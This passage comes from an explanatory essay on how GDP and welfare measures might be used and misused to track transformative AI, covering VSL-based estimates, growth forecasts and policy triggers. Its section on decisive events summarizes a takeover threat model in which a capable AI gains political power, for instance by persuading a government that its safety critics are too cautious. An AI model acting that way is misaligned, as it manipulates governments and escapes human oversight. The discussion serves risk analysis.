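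The formula can give the wrong answer because saving depends on what people expect, including disasters that may never happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would make a dollar ten times as valuable. If the interest rate equals ρ, people must expect the marginal utility of money to stay the same on average, so it has to fall by about 9% in every year without a disaster. An economist who applied the formula to a run of years without a disaster would assume that marginal utility had not fallen, and would overstate growth in well-being by about 10 percentage points a year.

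Trammell thinks some of this may have happened in the United States, where people who remembered the Great Depression may have saved for another one that never came, but he doubts that it explains everything. When he replaces actual interest rates with a risk-free return of about 7% a year and sets ρ to zero, well-being still rises by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% from the conventional formula. This supports the finding that well-being rose before 1980, but a gap between 61% and 46% is a much weaker result than one between fivefold and double.

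The baseline also assumes that people can buy annuities, which pay survivors a higher return by giving them the money of those who die. Without annuities, people have another reason not to save, because they may die before they can spend their savings. Growth in well-being is then about 1 percentage point a year higher, and the rise since 1940 is 12.8-fold or 17.3-fold, depending on the VSL series.

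### How good are the VSL data?

*Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) matched census records of men's wages to the fatal accident rate in each man's industry. It then estimated how much more the dangerous industries paid, after allowing for education, race, marital status and other differences. In 1990 dollars, the estimated value of a statistical life (VSL) rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980.

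Using the same method across four decades is an advantage when only the growth rate matters, since an error that doubles every estimate doesn't change the growth rate. But the series has only five dates, and it leaves out women because the accident figures didn't distinguish between the sexes. In the main group of workers, the estimate for 1960 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Costa and Kahn also could not properly separate compensation for fatal accidents from compensation for injuries. When they tried for 1980, the estimated effect of fatal risk on wages fell by about a quarter. They still believe the true VSL grew at least as fast as their figures, partly because benefits had become a larger part of workers' pay by 1980, so wages alone would miss more of the compensation for danger.

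Costa and Kahn could not get comparable accident data after 1980, so Trammell and Jones join their series to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. That figure is based on an average of nine studies, whose estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million at 2012 prices. Using the highest estimate instead of the average would turn the decline of 0.5% a year since 1980 into growth of about 0.3%, while using the lowest would make it a decline of about 1%. Trammell worried in his earlier post that joining figures from different methods might teach us little.

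The 2024 value of a statistical life (VSL) is the 2012 value of $9.1 million, updated for changes in prices and real incomes, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The update assumes that the VSL rises by 1% for every 1% rise in typical real earnings. If AI made life much better without raising those earnings, the official VSL would rise no faster than prices and would not reflect the improvement.

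The assumed link between income and the value of a statistical life (VSL) is also uncertain. Costa and Kahn found that the VSL rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% rise in income per person, while several reviews of other studies put the figure at 0.5% to 0.6%. With real incomes growing by 2% a year, this difference changes estimated growth in well-being by about 2 percentage points. VoxEU reports simulations that reproduce both results. A 10% rise in the hourly wage raised the VSL by 17%, but a 10% rise in earnings, which also depend on hours worked, raised it by 6%.

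Filling gaps in this way can make a price deflator necessary again. Incomes in current dollars are enough if the VSL is proportional to income. But in two of Trammell and Jones's other versions, the VSL rises by 0.7% or 1.3% for each 1% rise in real income, and measuring real income requires a deflator.

### What else could make people pay for safety?

Trammell lists several reasons why the VSL might rise without life getting better. People may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to care more about staying alive for the sake of others. Workers may also have misjudged the danger of their jobs. If miners in 1940 thought mining was safer than it was, they would have accepted too little extra pay, and the VSL would have risen as they learned the truth. Trammell considers both kinds of explanation somewhat plausible, but he doubts that any single adjustment could explain the whole gap between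 his results and conventional ones.

The formula also treats the population as one person, but the savers who influence interest rates may be older and richer than the young men whose wages are used to estimate the VSL. A young man who expects to earn much more later has less reason to save than the interest rate implies, which would make true growth in well-being faster than the formula's estimate. Expecting to need money for children would have the opposite effect.

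Since W covers the rest of a person's life, the measure also depends on what they expect. If people came to believe that AI would soon cure most diseases, they would have more to lose by dying now, and measured well-being would rise before any cure existed. If the cures never came, measured well-being would fall again.

### When nobody takes a dangerous job

If machines did every dangerous job, economists could no longer estimate the VSL from wages. They could study what people pay for safer cars or smoke detectors, but the Department of Transportation points out in its guidance that buyers often want such products for other reasons and can't choose exactly how much safety to buy. Economists could also survey people about what they would pay to avoid hypothetical risks, but the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the risk.

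Great abundance would cause a deeper problem by making extra money worthless to people. Trammell and Jones suggest that another dollar of spending may already be worth nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, in which case m is zero and W/m has no finite value. If everything people wanted were free, economists could not measure how much people valued their lives by how much money they would give up. New goods would help keep the measure usable by giving people a reason to want money again. But Trammell notes that new goods could raise the value of money by more than they raise well-being, as the phones did, and so make the VSL fall.

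The measure also applies only to people who make such choices for themselves. It doesn't directly cover young children, for example, who neither save nor accept risks for pay.

### Energy, welfare indexes and dashboards

Trammell expects there is "no general-purpose answer" to what should replace real GDP, and suggests different measures for different questions. He recommends energy consumption for measuring the physical scale of an economy, or how quickly it is using up the resources available to it.

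Energy use can be compared across years without valuing goods or choosing whose tastes to use, because a unit of energy is the same in every year. If self-replicating machines spread across deserts and later other planets, energy use would show the expansion even if measured GDP grew by 1.5% a year. But it would not show whether the machines were doing anything useful, and it would miss improvements in efficiency. If the energy used for lighting doubled and each unit produced four times as much light, people would have eight times as much light, but the measure would only double. For AI, energy use would include the electricity used by data centres but would not reflect any improvement in their answers.

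Welfare indexes are broader. In 2016, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow proposed one that combines consumption with leisure, inequality and life expectancy. It measures what fraction of American consumption would leave someone as well off as a person in another country. In 2005, for example, consumption per person in France was about 60% of the American level, but life expectancy was 80 years, compared with 77 in the United States.

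As a simplified example, suppose Americans consume $40,000 a year and live 77 years, while the French consume $24,000 and live 80 years. Suppose also that the value of a life is its length multiplied by ln(c/1,000), where c is annual consumption in dollars. A French life is then worth 80 × 3.18, or 254. An American would need to consume about $27,000 a year to match that, so counting life expectancy raises France's score from 60% of the American level to 68%. Counting leisure and inequality would raise it further, because the French work less and have more equal incomes.

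This works well for comparing countries whose people can buy much the same goods. Comparisons across time are harder because the index uses real consumption, and any flaws in that measure carry over to the index even if it measures lifespans perfectly. Trammell makes the same objection to the human development index, which combines income with health and education.

The string-quartet economy shows how the measures differ. In both cases below, people begin with 4 units of food and end with 40, but in one they also gain a quartet. The table assumes that lifespans, leisure and inequality don't change, that quartets use almost no energy, and that economists know the true VSL and interest rate.

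| Measure (start = 1) | With the quartet | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chained real GDP | 8.6 | 10 |
| Jones–Klenow index | 8.6 | 10 |
| Energy use | 10 | 10 |
| Well-being from the VSL formula | 1.84 | 1.22 |

Only the VSL formula ranks the economy with music higher, but its advantage depends on the assumption of perfect data. The figures 1.84 and 1.22 differ by a factor of about 1.5, and in the American calculation an error of half a percentage point in the interest rate would produce a gap that large over 84 years.

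Another approach is to report many indicators without combining them. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, welcome a new United Nations framework that offers such a dashboard. They want governments to pay attention to things GDP leaves out, such as caring for a parent at home or seeing a doctor within days instead of months. Many of these would still be worth tracking however strange the economy became, since a week's wait for a doctor is the same length in any year. But a list that people draw up now can't include the benefits of goods they haven't imagined, and a dashboard doesn't show whether there has been progress overall when some indicators improve and others get worse.

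Trammell tentatively suggests that real GDP can still measure how fast the world seems to be changing. If people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them, a good that takes half their budget should affect their sense of change much more than one that takes 0.01%. Free goods are an exception, since people can spend hours a day on an app that costs them nothing. The path dependence that makes GDP a poor measure of well-being is less of a problem here, because how much the world seems to have changed between two dates can reasonably depend on what happened in between.

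## What forecasts of explosive growth can and cannot tell us

Researchers who forecast AI have often used growth in output to gauge how much AI will change the world, mainly because it turned a vague idea into a number.

### How output became the yardstick

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explains that she made this precise by requiring economic growth to become ten times faster. Her written definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. AI that regulators kept out of most industries could therefore count as transformative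 even if growth never changed.

Cotra thought transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Her colleague Tom Davidson looked for economic evidence that this was too high. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

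Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 50 and it rebounded to 80 the next year, growth would be 60% but not explosive. They also define output as statistical agencies measure it, including new varieties of products, so their forecast is about the official index, with all its peculiarities. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

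Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined the speed of an AI takeoff by the growth of world output. In a slow takeoff, as the research group AI Impacts quotes him, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

A reply quoted in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the test to a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Total output also roughly doubled over the previous four years, as AI output rose from about 0.01 to 1, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. Total output would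 have grown by 12.5% over the previous four years, apart from any growth in human output, so the takeoff would count as fast.

This calculation adds AI output to human output, which assumes that a unit of each is always worth the same. That assumption can be far from true. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI inference output rose 39-fold in 2024, but spending on it rose only 2.4-fold. Measured GDP depends on spending shares, so two forecasters who agreed on what every AI system could do could still disagree about whether a takeoff was slow.

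### World output since 10,000 BCE

Economic history is one of Davidson's main reasons for taking 30% growth seriously. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a third, to 30%, might seem likely soon.

David Roodman, who later studied the falling price of AI, fitted a curve to these data in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy. His basic equation is

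g = s × y^B,

where g is the growth rate, y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, output grows exponentially. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that growth becomes about 46% faster every time output doubles. With any B above zero, output eventually becomes infinite, after 1/(B × g) years if nothing disturbs it.

At growth of 3%, that would take about 60 years. Roodman's median date is 2047, only 28 years after his data end. The date is this early because the curve that best fits the whole series has output growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. On that curve, growth passes 30% a year around 2040.

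Roodman also built a version with random shocks, in which output is still almost certain to become infinite, but he didn't take this literally. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that economic history is unstable and that a wide range of futures is credible. An earlier extrapolation also gives reason for caution. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth peaked in 1968.

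For most of these twelve thousand years, the output series mainly reflects population size. Its first figure, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by $400, the estimated cost of subsistence per person at 1990 prices. By 2019, output had risen about 46,000-fold. Population had grown about 1,900-fold and output per person about 24-fold, mostly since 1800.

It makes sense to say that there are 1,900 times as many people as in 10,000 BCE. But the 24-fold rise in output per person depends on comparing a hunter-gatherer's food with antibiotics, phones and air travel, and for reasons given earlier, there may be no quantity of the old goods equivalent to the new ones. As Trammell puts it, the main source of world growth shifted from making more copies of one object, the human body, to improving lives through new kinds of goods. The fact that a single curve fits growth before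 and after this shift quite well doesn't show that growth in the variety of goods will keep following a pattern set mainly by growth in the number of people.

Davidson argues that AI could restore a feedback loop that once accelerated growth. In the past, more ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, as people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI could do research, extra output could pay for more AI researchers. This gives a reason to expect faster invention, but how much of that invention would appear as measured growth depends on which goods it improves and how much people spend on them.

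#### How good are the old data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thought a one-off acceleration around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

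The pattern is sensitive to errors in the population estimate for year 1. Widely used estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rose from 0.037% a year before year 1 to 0.061% afterwards. But if the true population in year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Christiano, who disagreed with Garfinkel overall, accepted that errors could easily be larger than this.

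Estimates of income can also build in the theory that researchers want to test. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long found a simple relation between population growth and income per person in data from about 1850 to 1950, and used it to estimate world output for earlier periods with missing data. If a later study found population and output rising together in those periods, the result would partly reflect De Long's assumption. Researchers have few alternatives, since What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run, De Long's and one begun by Angus Maddison.

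Christiano replied that continuous acceleration is still a simpler explanation than a series of separate jumps, and fits the better data since 1500. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman conceded that the data were very bad, but pointed out that output would still head towards infinity even if the growth rate rose less than in proportion to the size of the economy. He was also open to separate jumps, which need not rule out another jump. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky found "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

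The increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution is well established, and it shows that growth rates can change a great deal. Growth figures for earlier periods are too weak to help predict when the next change will come.

### Robots that build robots

A stronger argument for explosive growth does not depend on ancient data. Trammell imagines robots that can make everything, including more robots. If there are K robots and each can build A robots a year, the economy's total output is AK. If people save a fraction s of it, they add sAK robots, so both the number of robots and total output grow at a rate of

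g = sA.

If a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, growth is sA − d.

Even unremarkable robots could produce rapid growth. If each can build one copy of itself a year and people save 30% of output, the economy grows by 30% a year, before accounting for wear and without new technology. If robots also become better at building robots, A rises and growth accelerates. To suggest how high A might go, Trammell notes that some octopuses can reproduce about 250,000-fold a year. If robots could match that and people saved 20% of output, the number of robots would grow about 50,000-fold a year.

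Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument using the cost of computing in 2023. In their model, growth exceeds 30% if the cost of an AI worker, c, is low enough:

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

The estimate of c, the cost of an AI worker, is $15,000, the price of enough computing to match a human brain. People would then have to save about 20% of output, a rate Western countries have managed in the past. This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the brain did ten times as much, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced.

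AI that did research would make fast growth easier to reach. Estimates for the American economy imply that doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%. If doubling all machines, including AI workers, raised output by more than 60%, doubling research as well would eventually more than double output. The next round of investment would then be more than twice as large, and growth would accelerate.

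#### Where the argument needs homothetic preferences

Using a single A for the whole economy treats output as one quantity, although robots would make many goods and might get better at making some much faster than others. This simplification is safe if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Otherwise, people may shift their spending towards slow-growing goods as they become richer, as in the string-quartet economy, and this may pull measured growth far below the growth rate of familiar goods.

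Trammell still calls the robot argument powerful and treats the growth it implies as a natural central case, because spending could also shift the other way.

Fully general robots would limit how far new goods could lower measured growth. Suppose robots' time is the only scarce input and any robot can make any good. If the number of robots doubles, people can buy at least twice as much of whatever they want at the old prices, since no good takes more robot time to make than before. Measured growth is then at least 100%, whatever people prefer. New goods can keep measured growth below the growth rate of robots only if their supply depends on something other than robots' time, such as a rare material, a lengthy safety trial, a human performer or specialised machines whose numbers grow more slowly.

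The argument also assumes that people keep saving. If more of the existing goods would benefit them little, they would have little reason to build more robots unless they expected new goods to become available.

Trammell's second argument is based on speed. If robots did everything 100 times as fast as people, they could fit the next thousand years of progress into ten. Growth of 2% a year for a thousand years multiplies output about 400-million-fold. Achieving the same increase in ten years requires growth of over 600% a year. But some research steps may have to happen one after another, and robots might invent different goods than people would have. Growth also might not have continued at 2% for a thousand years without robots.

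### Trammell's forecast

In August 2026, Trammell forecast the highest growth rate the economy will ever reach, counting only rates that last long enough for output to grow at least tenfold. He thinks that if machines automate everything, there is a 50% chance that the peak will be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. With growth now at about 3% a year, that range runs from 30% a year to 30-billion-fold a year. He gives a 25% chance to a lower peak and a 25% chance to a higher one.

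He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Besides the scarce goods mentioned earlier, it might be a natural resource used in production or some aspect of government. The chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate is therefore

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½,

so his overall median is ten times today's rate.

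This is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold, and both forecasts give growth that fast roughly even odds. But only Erdil and Besiroglu set a deadline, which is 2100. Trammell attributes two-thirds of the probability of a lower peak to goods or resources in fixed supply, and the rest to cases in which growth stays relatively slow even after full automation.

His range is so wide partly because nobody knows how people would spend their money if they were much richer. After 25 years of 30% growth, output would be about 700 times as large. Trammell notes that this increase is larger, in some sense, than the gap between subsistence and a middle-class life today. He has no idea how people that rich would choose between new kinds of goods and larger quantities of existing ones. He also thinks regulation and slow adoption could hold growth down for two or three decades.

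High measured growth would be easier to interpret than low growth. Chained output can grow by 30% a year for several years only if the output of goods that account for a substantial share of spending grows very fast. That would be a dramatic change, although not necessarily a beneficial one. Low growth, as in the earlier examples, could accompany either stagnation or abundance.

### Too few atoms?

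Karnofsky and the economist Robin Hanson have both argued that even today's rate of growth can last for only a small part of humanity's possible future. In his 2021 post *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculated that growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today's. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Hanson had made a similar argument in 2009.

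The calculation treats real GDP as an amount of stuff, so that an economy 3 × 10^70 times as large would contain, or be worth as much as, that many copies of today's goods. Growth in a chained index doesn't imply this. In the earlier example of ten successive new goods, real GDP rose 62-fold by the Fisher formula, although people could afford only 23% more of the original goods. If people kept shifting their spending from older goods to newer ones, about 390 such goods, or one every 21 years, would raise the index by Karnofsky's factor without any atom having to be worth more than today's world economy.

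The argument is stronger against the idea that people will keep inventing worthwhile goods for thousands of years. They may run out of ideas, or new goods may become too similar to old ones to attract much spending. But a count of atoms doesn't show when either would happen.

Physical limits do apply directly to robots, because the number of robots is a physical quantity. A million tonnes of robots growing 50,000-fold a year would outweigh the Earth in about three and a half years. But at that rate output would grow tenfold in about eleven weeks, so there is still room for the kind of peak Trammell forecasts. He cites work by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who argue that superintelligent robots could probably multiply about as fast as octopuses before they ran short of resources. Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the main uncertainties in their forecast, but find that people who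 appeal to physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

Material use and measured GDP can reach their limits at very different times. Robots might use up the available material within a few years, but GDP could keep rising for centuries as people rearranged that material into new goods.

### Decisive events before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo raises a separate problem that even a perfect measure of output would not solve. He argues that people worried about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. He thinks that point could easily come before growth in world output speeds up.

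AI advances could both speed up the world economy and let an AI gain political power, but the abilities and delays involved may differ. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to become cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies would have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. One very capable AI might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might need only to persuade a government that critics of its safety were too cautious. Governments might also keep their best AI for military use, so that its abilities never reached the market.

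Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Growth in world output didn't speed up much until about 1850. Estimates of output in 1700 are poor, but the conquests almost certainly came before the acceleration. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it shows that a relatively small technological advantage can change who holds power long before it changes world output.

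Weaker AI systems might instead transform the economy for years before any system could take power, which is closer to what Christiano expects. Kokotajlo accepts that this is plausible and claims only that the two events are loosely connected. In one of his scenarios, the point of no return comes first, and growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, the decisive AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it gains power long before it is cheap enough to do much ordinary work.

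Someone who waits for growth of 8% or 30% before taking the risk seriously could therefore be too late, even if the forecast of explosive growth proves correct.

### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies and AI policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

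The median respondent in every group forecast American GDP growth of about 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual long-run projection of 1.7%. Yet economists on average gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI completes almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days.

The researchers also asked economists to forecast growth if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast 3.5% a year. Over 24 years, growth at that rate would raise output 2.3-fold, while growth of 30% a year would raise it more than 500-fold.

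These answers don't directly contradict the robot argument, because the rapid scenario falls short of full automation. It describes what AI can do for no more than a human worker would cost, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay its use. Respondents could reasonably assume that people would still do some essential tasks. Other reasons they gave for expecting modest growth included past experience, slow adoption and possible shortages of infrastructure.

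An older survey that Davidson discusses produced similar results without asking about AI. Its experts expected world output per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and all of them thought growth was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%. The 2026 respondents considered detailed descriptions of powerful AI and still forecast growth within the historical range.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some of this disagreement could come from how GDP is calculated. One economist might expect AI to change little, while another expects it to make most current goods very cheap and leave people spending their money on scarcer ones. Both could forecast 3.5% growth. The survey's growth question can't distinguish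 these two views, but its question about work, which requires no price index, helps. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

Other forecasters have stopped using output as their main milestone. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century.

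People can check whether milestones like these have been reached without deciding how much a new good is worth in terms of old ones. They still have to decide which tasks to include and how well AI must perform them, and a list of today's occupations will become less informative as new ones appear. Reaching a milestone also doesn't show how AI has affected the economy. The two forecasts describe different achievements, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 doesn't directly measure their disagreement.

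### Policies triggered by GDP figures

A government that doubts AI will soon transform the economy might still agree to act if it does. It could pass a law now to pay everyone a basic income, or to restrict powerful AI systems, once growth reaches a certain rate. This would save time in a crisis, but GDP growth is a poor trigger for most such policies.

A threshold for GDP growth can give false alarms. American GDP grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after pandemic closures. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition would exclude the American rebound, because output was still below its earlier peak, and the Irish rise, because the definition uses world output. But a national law can't easily depend on a world figure, which takes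 longer to compile.

A GDP trigger could also fail to go off when workers need help, because they might lose most of their income while slow-growing new goods kept measured growth at 3%. If the purpose is to protect workers, the trigger should depend on wages, employment or the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. For example, a basic income could begin when that share passes 80%. Governments can calculate the share from incomes in current dollars, without deciding how much better this year's goods are than last year's.

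Policies with other aims need different triggers. If lawmakers want to limit dangerous AI, they can require tests of what systems can do, which would give some warning in Kokotajlo's scenarios. If they are worried about robots using up land and fuel, they can measure land and energy use directly. To judge whether the government can afford a programme, they need forecasts of tax revenue in dollars, which also don't require real GDP.

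Lawmakers who still want to use real growth would have to specify the index formula, the treatment of new goods and what happens when statisticians revise the figures. Otherwise, a law with a 30% threshold would leave those decisions to the people who compile the statistics. In the earlier example of a single year of AI growth, changing the formula alone raised the result from 0.7% to 6.9%.

Delay is another problem. The first official estimate of American GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, and later estimates revise it. If output were doubling every year, it would grow by about 19% in a quarter and another 6% before the first estimate came out. A rule that required a full year of fast growth would not take effect until output had more than doubled.
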